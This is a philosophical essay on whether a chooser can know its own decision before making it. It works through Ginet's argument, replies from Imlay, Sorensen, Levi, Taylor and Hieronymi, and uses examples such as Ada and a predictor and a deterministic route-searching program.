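# Can a chooser know its own decision before making it?

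## What is claimed, and what it would take to know a decision in advance

Foreknowledge of one's own decisions is a problem in the philosophy of action that also arises in decision theory, the philosophy of religion and the theory of computation. A decision is the event in which an agent settles which option it will take. Until then, the agent is undecided. The central claim is that an undecided agent cannot know which option it will decide on. Philosophers of religion care about this claim because, if it is true, an all-knowing God could not make decisions. Philosophers of free will care because some people believe that the past has already fixed all their choices but still deliberate.

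The best-known formulation comes from the philosopher Carl Ginet. As Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make up His Mind?*, reports it, Ginet held it "conceptually impossible" for a person to know what a decision of his will be before he makes it. That covers every moment up to the decision. Pendergraft, in *Against Deliberation Restrictions*, attacks a narrower claim: nobody can deliberate about a decision while knowing how that very deliberation will come out. (This leaves open what a person might know before she starts deliberating.) Richard La Croix, whose argument about God Kapitan defends, needed less again. Write $D_t(a)$ for "the agent decides at time $t$ to do $a$" and $K_s$ for "the agent knows at time $s$ that". Leaving out the word "impossible", the longest and the shortest reach of the claim are then

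$$\text{Ginet: } D_t(a) \rightarrow \forall s<t\; \neg K_s D_t(a) \qquad\quad \text{La Croix: } D_t(a) \rightarrow \exists s<t\; \neg K_s D_t(a)$$

La Croix's version is close to trivial for human beings, since nobody knew as an infant what she would decide at forty. It matters only for a being that has always known everything. For ordinary agents, the disputed thesis is the strong one, that a chooser cannot know its decision before making it.

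### Ada and Oscar

Suppose Ada must press either a red or a green button at noon, and Oscar can read the full state of her brain. At eleven, while Ada is still undecided, Oscar predicts that she will press green, writes this on a card, and seals it in an envelope. Ada settles on green at ten to twelve and presses it at noon. Ada could also be a program, with Oscar reading her code and memory instead of her brain.

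The thesis is that Ada did not know at eleven, or at half past, what she would decide, and could not have known. This is consistent with Oscar's having known at eleven, which he did if his method is good enough.

The word "uncertain" covers both not knowing and not having decided. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, calls the first epistemic uncertainty and the second agentive uncertainty, and he points out that one question can be uncertain in different ways for different people. A teacher and her student may both be uncertain what grade the student will get, because the teacher has not decided it and the student does not know it. Ada is in the teacher's position, and Oscar is in the student's until he reads her brain. The thesis adds that anyone who has not decided a matter also cannot know how she will decide it.

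People sometimes try to predict their own decisions. Hansson gives the example of a woman who has resolved to go to the gym twice a week and wonders whether to buy a twelve-month card. If she treats her future visits as something she is settling now, the card is a bargain. She could instead view them as an outsider would, remember that most beginners give up, and pay by the visit. She can gather evidence about her own later decisions, but the question is whether that evidence could ever amount to knowledge before she decides.

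The chooser must also know that the decision is her own. Suppose Ada works out from a file on "subject 14" that subject 14 will choose green, but does not realise that she is subject 14. She has foreseen her own decision without knowing that it is hers, so the thesis survives. Some critics of Ginet argue from our foreknowledge of other people's decisions. Kapitan replies that Ginet denies first-person knowledge, and that knowledge about a third person does not readily turn into it.

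### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. If it is true, the state of the world at eleven already fixes that Ada will choose green, so her ignorance can't be due to there being nothing yet to know. This makes the deterministic case the interesting one, because if her choice were still open, Oscar might be as ignorant of it as she is.

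Several philosophers have held that a deliberating agent must think of her choice as undetermined, and that a determinist who deliberates therefore contradicts herself. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, replies that this mistakes the scope of her belief. If Ada is a determinist, she believes that the past has fixed which button she will press. She can believe this without believing that the past has fixed green, or that it has fixed red, so her determinism is consistent with not knowing which button she will press.

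Determinism guarantees that an external predictor could predict Ada's decision. Such a predictor is an idealized one who stands outside the world and whose forecast changes nothing in it. Given the full state of the world at eleven, the laws and unlimited powers of calculation, an external Oscar would always get Ada right, because he would only have to work out what the state and the laws fix. The Oscar with the envelope is an embedded predictor, meaning that he is part of the world he predicts and his writing "green" is an event in it. The earlier state of the world fixes both what he writes and what Ada presses, but determinism alone does not make the two match. If Ada glimpses the card, his forecast even becomes one of the causes of what she does. Tiny errors of measurement can also grow until they ruin his forecast. For finite agents inside the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia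 of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, predictability and determinism "are simply not logically connected at all". When Ada tries to predict herself, she is an extreme kind of embedded predictor, because the forecast and the decision happen in the same head. A proof that she cannot know her decision early would therefore be no evidence against determinism, nor would a proof of determinism show that she can.

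### Decision, intention and act

Ada decides at ten to twelve, holds the resulting intention for ten minutes, and acts at noon. Soteriou, in *Determining the Future*, observes that the mental act of deciding fits awkwardly into this series. We act on decisions, but we do not first decide to make them.

During those ten minutes Ada presumably knows which button she will press. Knowing this act in advance is compatible with the thesis, because she has already made her decision. The thesis is that she cannot know the decision itself before she makes it.

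In practice, it is hard for an agent to know in advance what she will do without also knowing what she will decide. Kapitan (1986) argues that an agent regards an option as open only if she assumes that she would take it if and only if she chose to. Suppose Ada assumes this about pressing the green button, and somehow knows at eleven o'clock that she will press it. She can then infer that she will choose to press it, unless she expects the act to happen without her choice, as when someone plans to grab her hand and push it onto the button.

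Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives an example of how much predicting an action differs from deciding on it, even when the two agree. Neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her, credibly, that at lunchtime they will make her go for a walk. She predicts that she will walk, but the prediction does not make her do it. For her to walk intentionally, the scientists must make her decide to walk, and she will decide for reasons such as the fresh air, not because of evidence about the chip.

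Hieronymi explains the difference with two questions. Anyone can ask whether Ada will press green and use evidence to answer. Only Ada can settle whether *to* press green, and she does so by weighing the reasons for and against pressing. Pendergraft similarly distinguishes epistemic settling from practical settling. Usually, by settling whether to press green, Ada also settles whether she will. The dispute is about whether she can settle what she will do before she settles what to do. Pendergraft and Hieronymi both hold that she can.

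Many apparent cases of foreknowledge do not bear on the dispute. "I am deciding" often means "I am deliberating", and Ada can know at eleven that she will be deliberating at half past. She can also know that she will press one button or the other. She can know that if Oscar offers her money for red she will take it, but she does not know the outcome until she knows whether he will make the offer. The trickiest case is a decision she has already made. Kapitan (1984) describes someone who decides at night to swim at nine the next morning and, on waking, thinks of the swim again, still intending to do it. The second thought is foreseeable, but it only rehearses the decision made the night before. A real counterexample needs an agent who has not yet made up her mind but knows unconditionally what she will decide.

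### Knowledge, certainty and weaker attitudes

Replacing "know" in the thesis with a stronger or weaker term changes what is claimed. To be absolutely certain, Ada must have ruled out every possibility of error. Most current accounts of knowledge require less, so she can know that her train leaves at six even though a sudden strike is just conceivable. A confident belief can be false. Someone who gives green a probability of 0.9 has not ruled out red.

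Since certainty is the hardest of these to have, "Ada cannot be certain" is the weakest claim in the family, and "Ada cannot even believe it" is a very strong one. Authors do not always keep to the claim they started with. The philosopher Richard Taylor wrote about knowledge, but Kapitan remarks that his arguments support the claim about belief. Pendergraft considers a move to a weaker claim. His own cases involve people who know from testimony or past experience what they will decide, so an opponent could grant them knowledge and deny only that they are certain. He thinks this reply fails, but it defends a different thesis, and evidence against the original claim need not count against the weaker one.

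Probability one is not quite the same as certainty. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calls something a serious possibility when it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes, and he allows that an option may have probability zero and still be a serious possibility. Similarly, a dart thrown at random lands on some exact point, although each point had probability zero. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn also deny that a deliberating agent can have probabilities for her own options at all, because they tie probabilities to betting rates. *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* treats this denial as going beyond the popular view that deliberation excludes foreknowledge, and one can accept the popular view without accepting the denial.

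An agent may also deliberate while holding a belief about what it will do that it is not using. In Kapitan's example, Mr. Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three, and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44, when he is not thinking of the plan, he starts to wonder whether to play golf. He still believes he will go bowling, in the sense that the reminder will bring the belief straight back, yet he is deliberating. (He may not be *undecided*, since the decision he made at ten arguably still stands.) Kapitan responds by replacing the claim about what the agent believes with one about how she sees herself. On this revised claim, an agent who regards an option as open assumes that she has no belief yet about whether she will choose it. This fits what people say when asked. In another of Kapitan's examples, a hiker at a fork in the path is asked which way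 he will go, and answers that he cannot tell because he has not made up his mind. A sincere answer of that kind is evidence that the hiker feels uncertain, but showing that he has no relevant belief stored away would take a further argument.

### What "cannot" might mean

Hieronymi describes her target as the claim that deciding something one regards as certain is "impossible, irrational, unreasonable, or at least somehow problematic". This vagueness comes from the literature, and it matters more than any other ambiguity in the thesis.

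"Cannot" may mean that foreknowledge of a decision leads to a contradiction. Kapitan's argument about God has this form. If God decides something, there was an earlier time at which he did not know that he would. But God knows everything at every time, so at that earlier time he both knew it and did not. Ada does not know everything at every time, so an argument for a contradiction in her case needs a different second premise.

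A second meaning is that the concept of deciding rules out foreknowledge, much as the concept of a widow rules out a living husband. On this reading, Ada might well know at eleven that she will press green, and then press it, but nothing that happened in between would count as her deciding.

Or her reasoning may be at fault. Levi claims that a person facing a choice *should* judge each option a serious possibility, and people can fail to do so. On this view, an agent might know her decision in advance, but she would be making a mistake in reasoning.

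Finally, Ada may be unable to compute the answer. She might have all the relevant information and still not finish the calculation by noon, or there might be no general method for the calculation. A faster brain would help only with the first problem.

The same evidence can refute one reading of the claim without affecting another. Suppose Ada announces at eleven that she knows she will choose green, and she is right. Someone who holds the conceptual reading will answer that she had already decided. Someone who thinks foreknowledge is irrational can accept her report and criticise her for it. Someone who believes in a computational limit will want to see how she worked it out, and someone who claims that foreknowledge leads to a contradiction must reject either her report or one of their own premises.

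The main arguments aim at different readings:

- Ginet argues from what deciding is: it takes a person from not knowing what she will do to knowing it. The sense of "cannot" is conceptual.
- Another argument holds that certainty about a choice removes the other options, so that there is nothing left to choose. Some versions make this a conceptual point, while Levi's makes it a requirement of rationality.
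- Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine cannot predict all of its own future states, whatever its speed. This concerns computing power, in the sense that no better machine would help.
- Predictions told to the person they are about can defeat themselves. For an agent who always does the opposite of what she hears, the assumption that she hears a correct prediction is contradictory.
- Donald MacKay argued that a prediction which observers are right to accept may have no binding claim on the chooser's belief. His "cannot" is about what Ada would be mistaken to disbelieve, which puts it nearest to the sense concerned with rationality.
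- Results in computability and complexity theory bear on whether a program can learn its own output sooner than by running to the end. The sense is again computing power, including plain lack of time.
- Some programs choose by searching for proofs about their own actions. For suitably built ones, a proof of the coming choice would lead the program to choose otherwise, so the aim is a contradiction.

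## The argument that deciding must start from not knowing

A person can become certain of what she will do either from evidence, such as how she has behaved before, or by making up her mind. Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, argued that certainty from evidence leaves no room for a decision. Suppose hay fever has made Ada sneeze in every garden she has visited. She can be certain that she will sneeze in the next one, but she doesn't decide to sneeze. If she claims the same kind of certainty about pressing green, Hampshire and Hart think she implies that the pressing will also be in some way involuntary. If it is voluntary, she will be uncertain about it until she decides, and her reasons for pressing green will end her uncertainty.

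The two kinds of certainty do differ, as Hieronymi's contrast between predicting a walk and deciding to take one illustrates. Soteriou adds that they differ in what entitles a person to give them up. If Ada has worked out when the tide will come in, she needs new evidence before she may believe otherwise. But if she has decided to swim tomorrow, she can drop the plan, and with it the assumption that she will swim, without learning anything new.

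This doesn't yet make the two incompatible. Ada can find the total of a bill by adding it up and also by asking the waiter. Hampshire and Hart must also show that if Ada is certain on evidence that she will press green, then pressing green is not up to her. Whether that follows depends on the evidence. Her record with hay fever is evidence that she will sneeze whatever she decides. But if she has always chosen green, that is evidence that she will *decide* on green, and whether she presses it still depends on her decision.

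Soteriou's contrast suggests a better argument for exclusion. If Ada expects green on the evidence, she isn't entitled to give up that expectation until she learns something new. But while she is still deciding, she believes she is free to settle on red at once, so it seems that she must both keep the expectation and be free to drop it. I think the answer is that being free to choose red is different from being entitled to expect red. Ada can believe that nothing stops her from choosing red and also have good evidence that she won't.

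Still, something does seem wrong with a person who only predicts. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man with a windfall who says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it or repairing his house would be better, but insists that he is simply predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. On this account, his fault is a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for a form of self-deception, because he speculates about his conduct when it is his to decide. But this is a fault in how he approaches the choice. It doesn't make his prediction false or his grounds for it weak, so it gives no reason to deny that he knows what he will do.

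### Ginet's argument

Carl Ginet's article *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962) goes from a claim about knowledge to a conclusion about causes. The argument has six steps:

1. To decide what to do is to pass from not knowing what one will do to knowing it.
2. A person who knew what she was going to decide would already know what she was going to do.
3. She would then have no such passage to make, so she could not decide.
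4. So nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it.
5. If a decision had causes, the person making it could in principle infer it from them beforehand.
6. So decisions have no causes.

Imlay (1966), in *The Freedom of Intentional Action and the Concept of Responsibility*, makes a similar argument and gives more support for its separate steps. He grants that intentions cause actions but denies that anything causes the decisions from which intentions often come.

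Imlay supports the claim that deciding starts from ignorance by asking why anyone would bother to decide when she already knew what she would decide. He says this would be superfluous and therefore absurd, because the passage from uncertainty to certainty is an essential element of coming to a decision. His argument depends on that passage being essential. Superfluity alone would not be enough, since people often do superfluous things, such as checking a door they know they have locked.

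Imlay also argues that if Ada knows she will decide on green, nobody could seriously take her to be undecided. In his view she is decided on green, and a person who is decided no longer has to decide. He denies that this begs the question, because a person can be decided on a course of action without ever having made a decision about it. That is true, but the disputed premise is that Ada must be decided on green if she knows she will decide on it. An opponent will say that Ada can expect to settle on green while the considerations on each side still leave her torn, and Imlay gives no independent reason for ruling this out.

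He also says that certainty is an inevitable consequence of deciding, not the reason people decide. This makes step 1 harder to defend, because if deciding produces certainty, it might do so even in someone who was already certain from another source. Similarly, switching on a lamp normally takes a room from dark to light, but one can also switch on a lamp in a room that is already lit.

Ginet's argument therefore requires that passing from ignorance to knowledge be part of deciding. Soteriou considers the idea that a decision gives someone new knowledge about her future. He thinks this is partly right but incomplete, because working out what will probably happen can also give her such knowledge. Someone who has decided to act has committed herself to bringing the action about, whereas someone who has only predicted it can wait for it to happen. If this commitment is what makes an event a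 decision, someone could make a decision that she already expected to make.

### Knowing the decision and knowing the act

Step 2 assumes that Ada cannot know what she will decide without knowing what she will do. Suppose she knows at eleven that she will decide at ten to twelve to press green. She still might not press it, because a fire alarm could clear the building before noon, or she could forget which button she chose or change her mind at five to twelve. So "I will decide to press green" can be true when "I will press green" is false, and she could know the first without knowing the second.

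Ginet could answer that in ordinary cases Ada also knows that none of this will happen. The larger difficulty is for step 1, because the same risks, such as a fire alarm, remain after she has decided on green. If they are serious enough to keep her from knowing at eleven what she will do, they also keep her from knowing it at ten to twelve, and then her decision did not take her from ignorance to knowledge. Imlay replies to this objection by distinguishing Ada's certainty about what she will do from what she actually does. But then her decision takes her only to a certainty that may turn out to be mistaken, not to knowledge.

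One could fix the step by saying that a decision settles what Ada will *try* to do. The fire alarm is then less of a problem, since she might start towards the button before anyone stopped her. But forgetting and changing her mind are as much of a problem as before.

Or one could say that a decision settles what Ada *intends*. She does not intend to press green before it, but she does afterwards, and nothing that happens later can change the fact that she intended it at ten to twelve. This change can still happen if she knows about it in advance. A person can know at breakfast that she will be asleep at midnight without being asleep yet, and Ada could likewise know at eleven that she will intend to press green without intending it yet. The same reply applies to the suggestion that deciding gives her knowledge of what she *has decided*. She has not decided at eleven, so she cannot already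 have that knowledge then, whatever else she knows.

I think this is the most serious problem for the first half of the argument. If deciding is supposed to change what Ada knows about her future act, it often doesn't. If it is a change in what she intends, she could know about that change in advance and still have to make it.

### Roxbee Cox's examples

J. W. Roxbee Cox, in *Can I Know Beforehand What I Am Going to Decide?*, replied that people often talk as if they knew their decisions in advance. Imlay quotes five examples:

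- A man who comes up to the city always ends up at a French restaurant, and has no doubt that he will decide on one next week.
- A driver disapproves of drinking before driving, but knows that someone will persuade him to have a whisky after the meeting.
- A parent has hardly considered whether to buy a television set. Everyone he knows with young children ends up with one, so he is sure that he will decide to get one.
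- A woman has no real desire to marry, but knows that she will give in after a man has badgered her.
- A correspondence-chess player decides on a move that he will not send until next week. He knows that he will have forgotten it by then, and that he will decide on the same move when he considers the question again.

Whether any of these people really has foreknowledge depends partly on how certainty affects a choice, but Imlay's replies bear directly on Ginet's premises. He says some of the speakers, such as the restaurant-goer and the parent, use "know" loosely and could still have doubts. He thinks a person knows something in the primary sense only if her grounds entitle her to disregard further evidence. But he accepts the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's point that such grounds need not logically guarantee that what she knows is true. It may be enough that further inquiry would be pointless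 for normal purposes. A man who has chosen a French restaurant on every visit might well meet this standard. Imlay's reply therefore works only if knowledge of one's own decisions must meet a higher standard than other knowledge, and he gives no reason why it should.

Imlay suspects that the driver and the woman are in bad faith. The woman may have already decided to marry, and she may talk about being badgered to avoid admitting it to herself. Some people surely do this, but we would need evidence that she does. Inferring that she has already decided because she knows what she will decide would assume what Imlay is trying to prove.

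Imlay calls the chess example irrelevant because the player has already made his decision and then forgotten it. I don't think he can dismiss it so quickly. Ginet's claim covers every moment before a decision, and Imlay himself allows that the player must decide again because he has forgotten. The player knows today what he will decide next week, but by then he has forgotten it and is undecided again. So the example counts against the claim that nobody ever knows a decision beforehand, but not against the claim that nobody knows it *while undecided*.

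### From ignorance to the absence of causes

Suppose that steps 1 to 4 succeed after all, and Ada cannot know her decision before she makes it. Let $G$ stand for "Ada will decide on green at ten to twelve", and $K_A G$ for "Ada knows beforehand that $G$". With $\Diamond$ for "it is possible that", the rest of the argument is

$$\neg\Diamond K_A G, \qquad G \text{ has causes} \rightarrow \Diamond K_A G, \qquad \text{so } G \text{ has no causes.}$$

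The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on step 5, which requires that *Ada* could infer her decision from causes sufficient to produce it. The step is tempting because an external predictor could make that inference, but a particular person may be unable to know a fact that someone else can know.

Take the sentence "It is raining and Ada does not know that it is raining." It might well be true. She may be in a room without windows while Oscar stands in the rain outside, and then Oscar can know that it is true. Ada cannot. Write $r$ for "it is raining" and suppose that she did know the whole sentence:

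$$K_A(r \wedge \neg K_A r)$$

Suppose Ada knows that it is raining and that she does not know it is raining. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so Ada knows that it is raining, $K_A r$. She also knows that she does not know it is raining. Only truths can be known, so she does not know it is raining, $\neg K_A r$. The supposition therefore leads to a contradiction, even though it could be raining without Ada knowing it.

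The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls such truths blindspots. Dodd (2017), in *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots*, defines a blindspot for a person at a time as a consistent proposition that the person cannot know at that time. The sentence about the rain is true for everyone, including Ada, so this idea is more modest than MacKay's suggestion that observers and the chooser may relate differently to the truth of a prediction. The events the sentence describes also have ordinary causes, since a weather front brought the rain and the lack of windows keeps Ada from knowing about it. A truth about events that have causes can therefore be impossible for a particular person to know.

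Sorensen (1984), in *Uncaused decisions and pre-decisional blindspots*, applied the notion to decisions. If Ginet's steps 1 to 4 are right, Ada decides on green only if she did not know beforehand that she would, so $G \rightarrow \neg K_A G$. Knowledge requires truth, so $K_A G \rightarrow G$. Together these give $K_A G \rightarrow \neg K_A G$, so Ada does not know $G$. The derivation uses no premise about causes and does not limit what Oscar can know. If the nature of deciding explains why Ada cannot know her decision, her ignorance is not evidence that the decision lacks causes.

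A defender of step 5 might object that the sentence about rain mentions Ada's ignorance, whereas the causes of her decision are ordinary facts about her desires and surroundings. She could learn these one by one and then infer what she will decide. But learning them would change her. Suppose Ada's friends plan a surprise party and can predict that she will gasp when they turn on the lights. One cause of the gasp is that nobody has told her about the party, so learning about it would not necessarily let her foresee the same gasp. Similarly, if her decision comes about only when she does not know it in advance, her ignorance is among the conditions from which Oscar predicts it.

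Imlay anticipates part of this. Suppose Ada infers from her desire for green that she will choose green, and the inference makes her want to choose red instead. Then, he says, the desire for green was not the effective cause of her choice. She might then want to frustrate the new desire, and so on, but the series must stop or she would never do anything. When it stops, she could infer her decision from the desire that remained.

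This shows at most that some desire is the last one. Imlay needs a moment when Ada has that desire, knows that it is the last and that it will be effective, has inferred what she will decide, and is *still undecided*. Her decision can have a cause without there being such a moment. The last desire might produce the decision at once, or only because she has not yet worked out its effect.

### Whether a decision with causes would be pointless

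Imlay concedes that a determinist need not accept step 5. She can agree that people never know their decisions in advance, and explain this by their ignorance of some of the causes. She can add that if they did learn the causes, those causes might no longer be sufficient and others might replace them. Imlay answers that a decision would be pointless if Ada could know that it had *any* cause, even without knowing which. People think a decision matters only if it is up to them. Imlay says that if a desire has already fixed the outcome, the decision merely approves it.

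This is a different argument, because it no longer depends on Ada being able to work out what she will decide. It also assumes that the outcome would be the same without the decision. That assumption is false if Ada's liking for green leads her to press green only through her decision, because without the decision she wouldn't press it.

Imlay replies to this rejoinder that if desires work through decisions, agents who understood this would make decisions *in order to* do what they desire. They could then desire something too little to bother deciding about it, and so decide not to decide. He thinks this makes no sense and leads to a regress. But a decision can be a link in a causal chain without anybody choosing it as a means. Digestion, for example, is a link between eating lunch and being nourished, and nobody has to choose to digest.

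He also objects that weighing the pros and cons would only register the weights that the desires already had. He is right that people often have to decide whether to accept those weights. Ada may notice that she wants green only because of an advertisement, and discount the desire. But her noticing and discounting could have causes too. Imlay proposes instead that the decision adds a force of its own, and he admits that this force seems inexplicable if it comes from nothing outside the decision.

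### A program halfway through its search

Now suppose Ada is a deterministic program that has to pick the cheapest of a thousand delivery routes. She works out the cost of each route, one at a time, records the cheapest so far, and announces the winner after the last one. Halfway through, she has route 212 recorded. The code and the list of routes already determine what she will announce, and each step of the search causes the next. Oscar, who has the same code and list and a faster machine, may already have the answer.

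Ada does not have her answer yet. Even if route 212 eventually wins, so far it is only the cheapest of the five hundred she has examined. Her note would be the same if route 730 were cheaper. If finishing the search counts as her decision, then she does not know her decision beforehand, even though it has causes. Anyone who denies that a program can decide will not accept this as a counterexample to Ginet's conclusion, but it shows that a system can lack its answer without any gap in the causes that lead to it. The causes do not make the search pointless, since without it she would have nothing to announce.

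The example does not show that a chooser *must* be ignorant. Suppose a programmer saves the answer from yesterday's run in a file, and today Ada reads the file at the start but searches the same list again anyway. If her code makes her announce whatever the file contains, one can reasonably say that the answer was settled before she began searching. But if her code makes her announce only what the search finds, then halfway through she already has the correct answer from a reliable source, while her announcement still depends on work she has not finished. A defender of Ginet would have to say that merely reading the file prevents today's search from ending in a decision.

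## Whether certainty about a choice leaves anything to choose

A program that reads yesterday's answer from a file and then searches the same list again has its result before the search ends. Levi's argument about full belief, or absolute certainty, gives a reason to think that a chooser in this position has nothing left to decide. If a person is certain that the last train has gone, catching it is no longer a serious possibility for her, even if the train is still at the platform.

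Let $K$ be everything Ada fully believes, and let $G$ and $R$ be the statements that she will press green and that she will press red. Applied to her, the argument goes:

1. Red is open to Ada, by her own lights, only if pressing it is a serious possibility for her, which means that $K$ does not imply $\neg R$.
2. Ada is certain that she will press green and that she will press only one button, so $K$ implies $\neg R$.
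3. Red is therefore not open to her, and green is her only option.
4. A person with only one option has no choice to make.

Step 2 is simple logic. For step 4, Levi appeals to ordinary speech, saying that "in common parlance" a person who sees only one option has no choice. He objects that rules for choosing would become empty, not that such a person is incoherent. The rule "take the cheapest route" is useful because it separates the available routes one may take from those one may not. If Ada is always certain that she will follow the rule, then by step 1 the more expensive routes are never open to her, so the rule never excludes anything she could have done.

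But this consequence depends on step 1. Without it, the more expensive routes remain available to Ada even though she is certain she won't take them, and the rule still excludes them. So the worry that rules would be empty is not an independent reason to accept step 1.

An example from Kapitan supports it better. Nadia goes into an ice cream shop, believing she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste and knows it would give her a horrible rash, and she has come to believe that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Kapitan says she no longer considers chocolate an open alternative, although nothing would stop her from ordering it.

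Even if Levi's argument succeeds, it covers only the options a person is deciding among at the moment. Stephen White makes this point in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* and notes that Levi stresses it himself. Suppose Ada is deciding whether to phone her mother. Levi's argument does not rule out her predicting what she would later decide to say on the phone. It is therefore narrower than Ginet's claim, which covers every moment before a decision.

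### Taylor's premise

Richard Taylor's article *Deliberation and Foreknowledge* (1964) is a standard source for the similar claim that nobody can deliberate about what she already knows she will do. According to Kapitan, Taylor holds that a person who deliberates must assume that what she does will be up to her. Taylor thinks she cannot assume this if she believes that her choice will result from earlier conditions she has no control over.

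Lee (2004), in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument (IP3 377bf)*, sets out Taylor's argument against determinism. Taylor holds that people can deliberate about their actions, but that nobody can deliberate about an action she could know of in advance. Determinism would make such knowledge possible, so Taylor concludes that determinism is false.

The premise about what it is *possible* to know is much stronger than the claim about what a person does know. A detective story can keep a reader in suspense until she reads the last page, even though she could turn to it at any time. Likewise, knowing what she will do might stop Ada from deliberating, but it doesn't follow that merely being able to know would. A determinist can accept Taylor's claim about knowledge and say that people deliberate because they lack it.

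Taylor's claim is also harder to defend than Levi's. Levi says that a person who is deciding *should not* be certain what she will choose, while Taylor says that she *cannot* even know it. Suppose someone knows that she will accept a job but allows a remote chance that she won't. If she is still deliberating, she is a counterexample to Taylor's claim but not to Levi's, because she isn't certain.

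Pendergraft counts Taylor among the philosophers who think that knowing what will happen rules out deliberating about it. In *Against Deliberation Restrictions*, Pendergraft starts from a simple model on which deliberation requires a person to have alternatives and genuinely weigh them, but not to be ignorant of the result. On this model, people weigh alternatives because they are unsure which is best, and they can be unsure of that even when they are sure which one they will choose. For example, if Ada's sister has always predicted Ada's choices correctly, Ada may believe her sister's prediction that she will choose the smaller flat and still not see why it is the better one.

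### People who are sure what they will decide

The newest full treatment of the question is Hieronymi's paper for a meeting of the Aristotelian Society on 18 May 2026. In her handout, *Decision and Prediction*, she calls the view she opposes the "target claim". On this view, nobody can properly decide a matter while regarding the outcome as certain, or at least nobody can do both from the same "point of view".

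The phrase "point of view" comes from a tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wanted to reconcile human freedom with science. In this tradition, a person can predict her future from the standpoint of an observer or decide it from the standpoint of an agent, but she can't properly do both at once. Someone who holds this view can grant that Ada is certain as an observer, but add that she must set that certainty aside when she decides.

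Hieronymi objects that people combine predictions with decisions all the time. A player who expects to lose a match may decide to throw it to save her strength. A volunteer who believes that neuroscientists will make her go for a walk may decide to go now to avoid waiting around. In both cases the prediction is part of the person's reason for her decision, so she can hardly be ignoring it. Hieronymi instead separates prediction from decision by the question each one answers and the reasons that bear on it, which does not require anyone to switch standpoints.

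Hieronymi offers counterexamples to the claim that people can't decide to do what they are already certain they will do. In what she calls happy cases, people are certain that they will do what they also want themselves to do. For example, a woman is certain that she will take a job or marry her partner. Her best friend or therapist may be certain of it too, and for the same reasons, because they know what she cares about and what she will find convincing. Hieronymi says that this certainty doesn't prevent the woman from deciding, and that it would be unreasonable for her not to decide, since she won't have the job unless she accepts it.

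Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is *certain* from one that is *impervious* to a person's efforts. Death is both. Everyone will die some day whatever they decide, so it makes no sense to decide whether to die. But an outcome can be impervious without being certain. Someone may have a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming a terminal illness, and nothing she decides will alter that chance. The job is certain but not impervious, because it still depends on the chooser's decision.

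| | Depends on the person's decision | Does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | Taking the job | Dying some day |
| **Uncertain** | Which path a hiker takes at a fork | Whether the genetic condition becomes an illness |

Deciding is pointless in the right-hand column, whether or not the outcome is certain. The job example shows why a certain outcome can still leave people something to decide. They will think otherwise if they picture a certain outcome as one that will come about whatever they do.

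Because a decision always involves alternatives, an opponent could argue instead that a person deciding whether to walk must regard her future as open, and that she can't regard it as both open and certain. Hieronymi replies that the future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on the person's decision. The person can accept this and still be certain how she will decide. She also doesn't have to entertain the alternative in any robust sense, just as someone who settles whether twice two is four rules out the answer "no" without ever treating it as possibly true.

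The comparison with arithmetic is weaker for hard choices. A woman wondering whether to adopt a child will surely think at length about her life without one. But thinking about a future in detail is different from believing that it might happen. People can think in detail about how their lives would have gone if they had never left their home town, even though they know they left.

This reply works against an opponent who first uses "open" to mean "dependent on a decision" and then treats it as meaning "uncertain". It doesn't answer Levi, who says from the start that an option must be a serious possibility. To answer him, we need either an example of someone who is certain what they will choose but hasn't yet decided, or a better account of what makes something an option.

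### Whether they have already decided

The standard reply to the happy cases is that these people have already made up their minds. On this view, the woman's certainty that she will take the job results from her decision to take it.

Hieronymi grants some of this. If the woman predicts her choice by thinking about the salary and the work, she is thinking about the things that would lead her to accept, and she may decide in the process. The opponent also has an answer to cases in which someone is sure that her resolve will hold, such as a whistle-blower who comes forward because she knows that she won't back down. Perhaps she knows only that *if* she comes forward, she will see it through, which leaves open whether she will come forward.

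Hieronymi therefore turns to testimony. A woman's therapist is confident that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts the therapist and says, "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is complicated and momentous, and she does not yet see the reasons for it in the way the therapist expects she will. According to the claim Hieronymi disputes, the woman must suspend her confidence before she can decide. Hieronymi thinks that as the woman slowly comes to see the reasons for adopting, she will instead grow more confident that the therapist knows her well.

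To say that this woman has already secretly decided, we would need a way to tell someone who has decided from someone who merely knows what she will do. Suppose Ada and her cousin Ruth are both sure that they will adopt, Ada because she has made up her mind and Ruth because her therapist predicted it. The therapist then calls Ruth to say that she had been looking at another client's notes. Ruth now has no idea what she will do, but Ada still plans to adopt because her certainty didn't depend on a therapist's prediction.

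Ruth and Ada will also treat new reasons differently. If Ruth learns that her employer gives very little leave to new parents, she will add this to the considerations she is already weighing. Ada will first ask whether it is serious enough to reopen the question. This is a difference of degree, because people who have decided can reconsider. Marušić and Schwenkler draw a sharper distinction in *Agency and Evidence*. They say that once a person has decided to do something, simply wanting not to do it gives her no reason to abandon the decision. If they are right, reluctance is something for Ada to get over, but Ruth may have to weigh it in making her decision.

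Planning is a poorer test. Hieronymi remarks that someone who trusts such a prediction may do a little planning based on it, so Ruth could clear out the spare room before she has decided anything.

Ruth can be sure that she will adopt and still be disposed to refuse if a strong enough reason turns up, as long as she is also sure that none will. Similarly, a driver can be sure that she will get home without braking hard and still be ready to brake if a child runs into the road.

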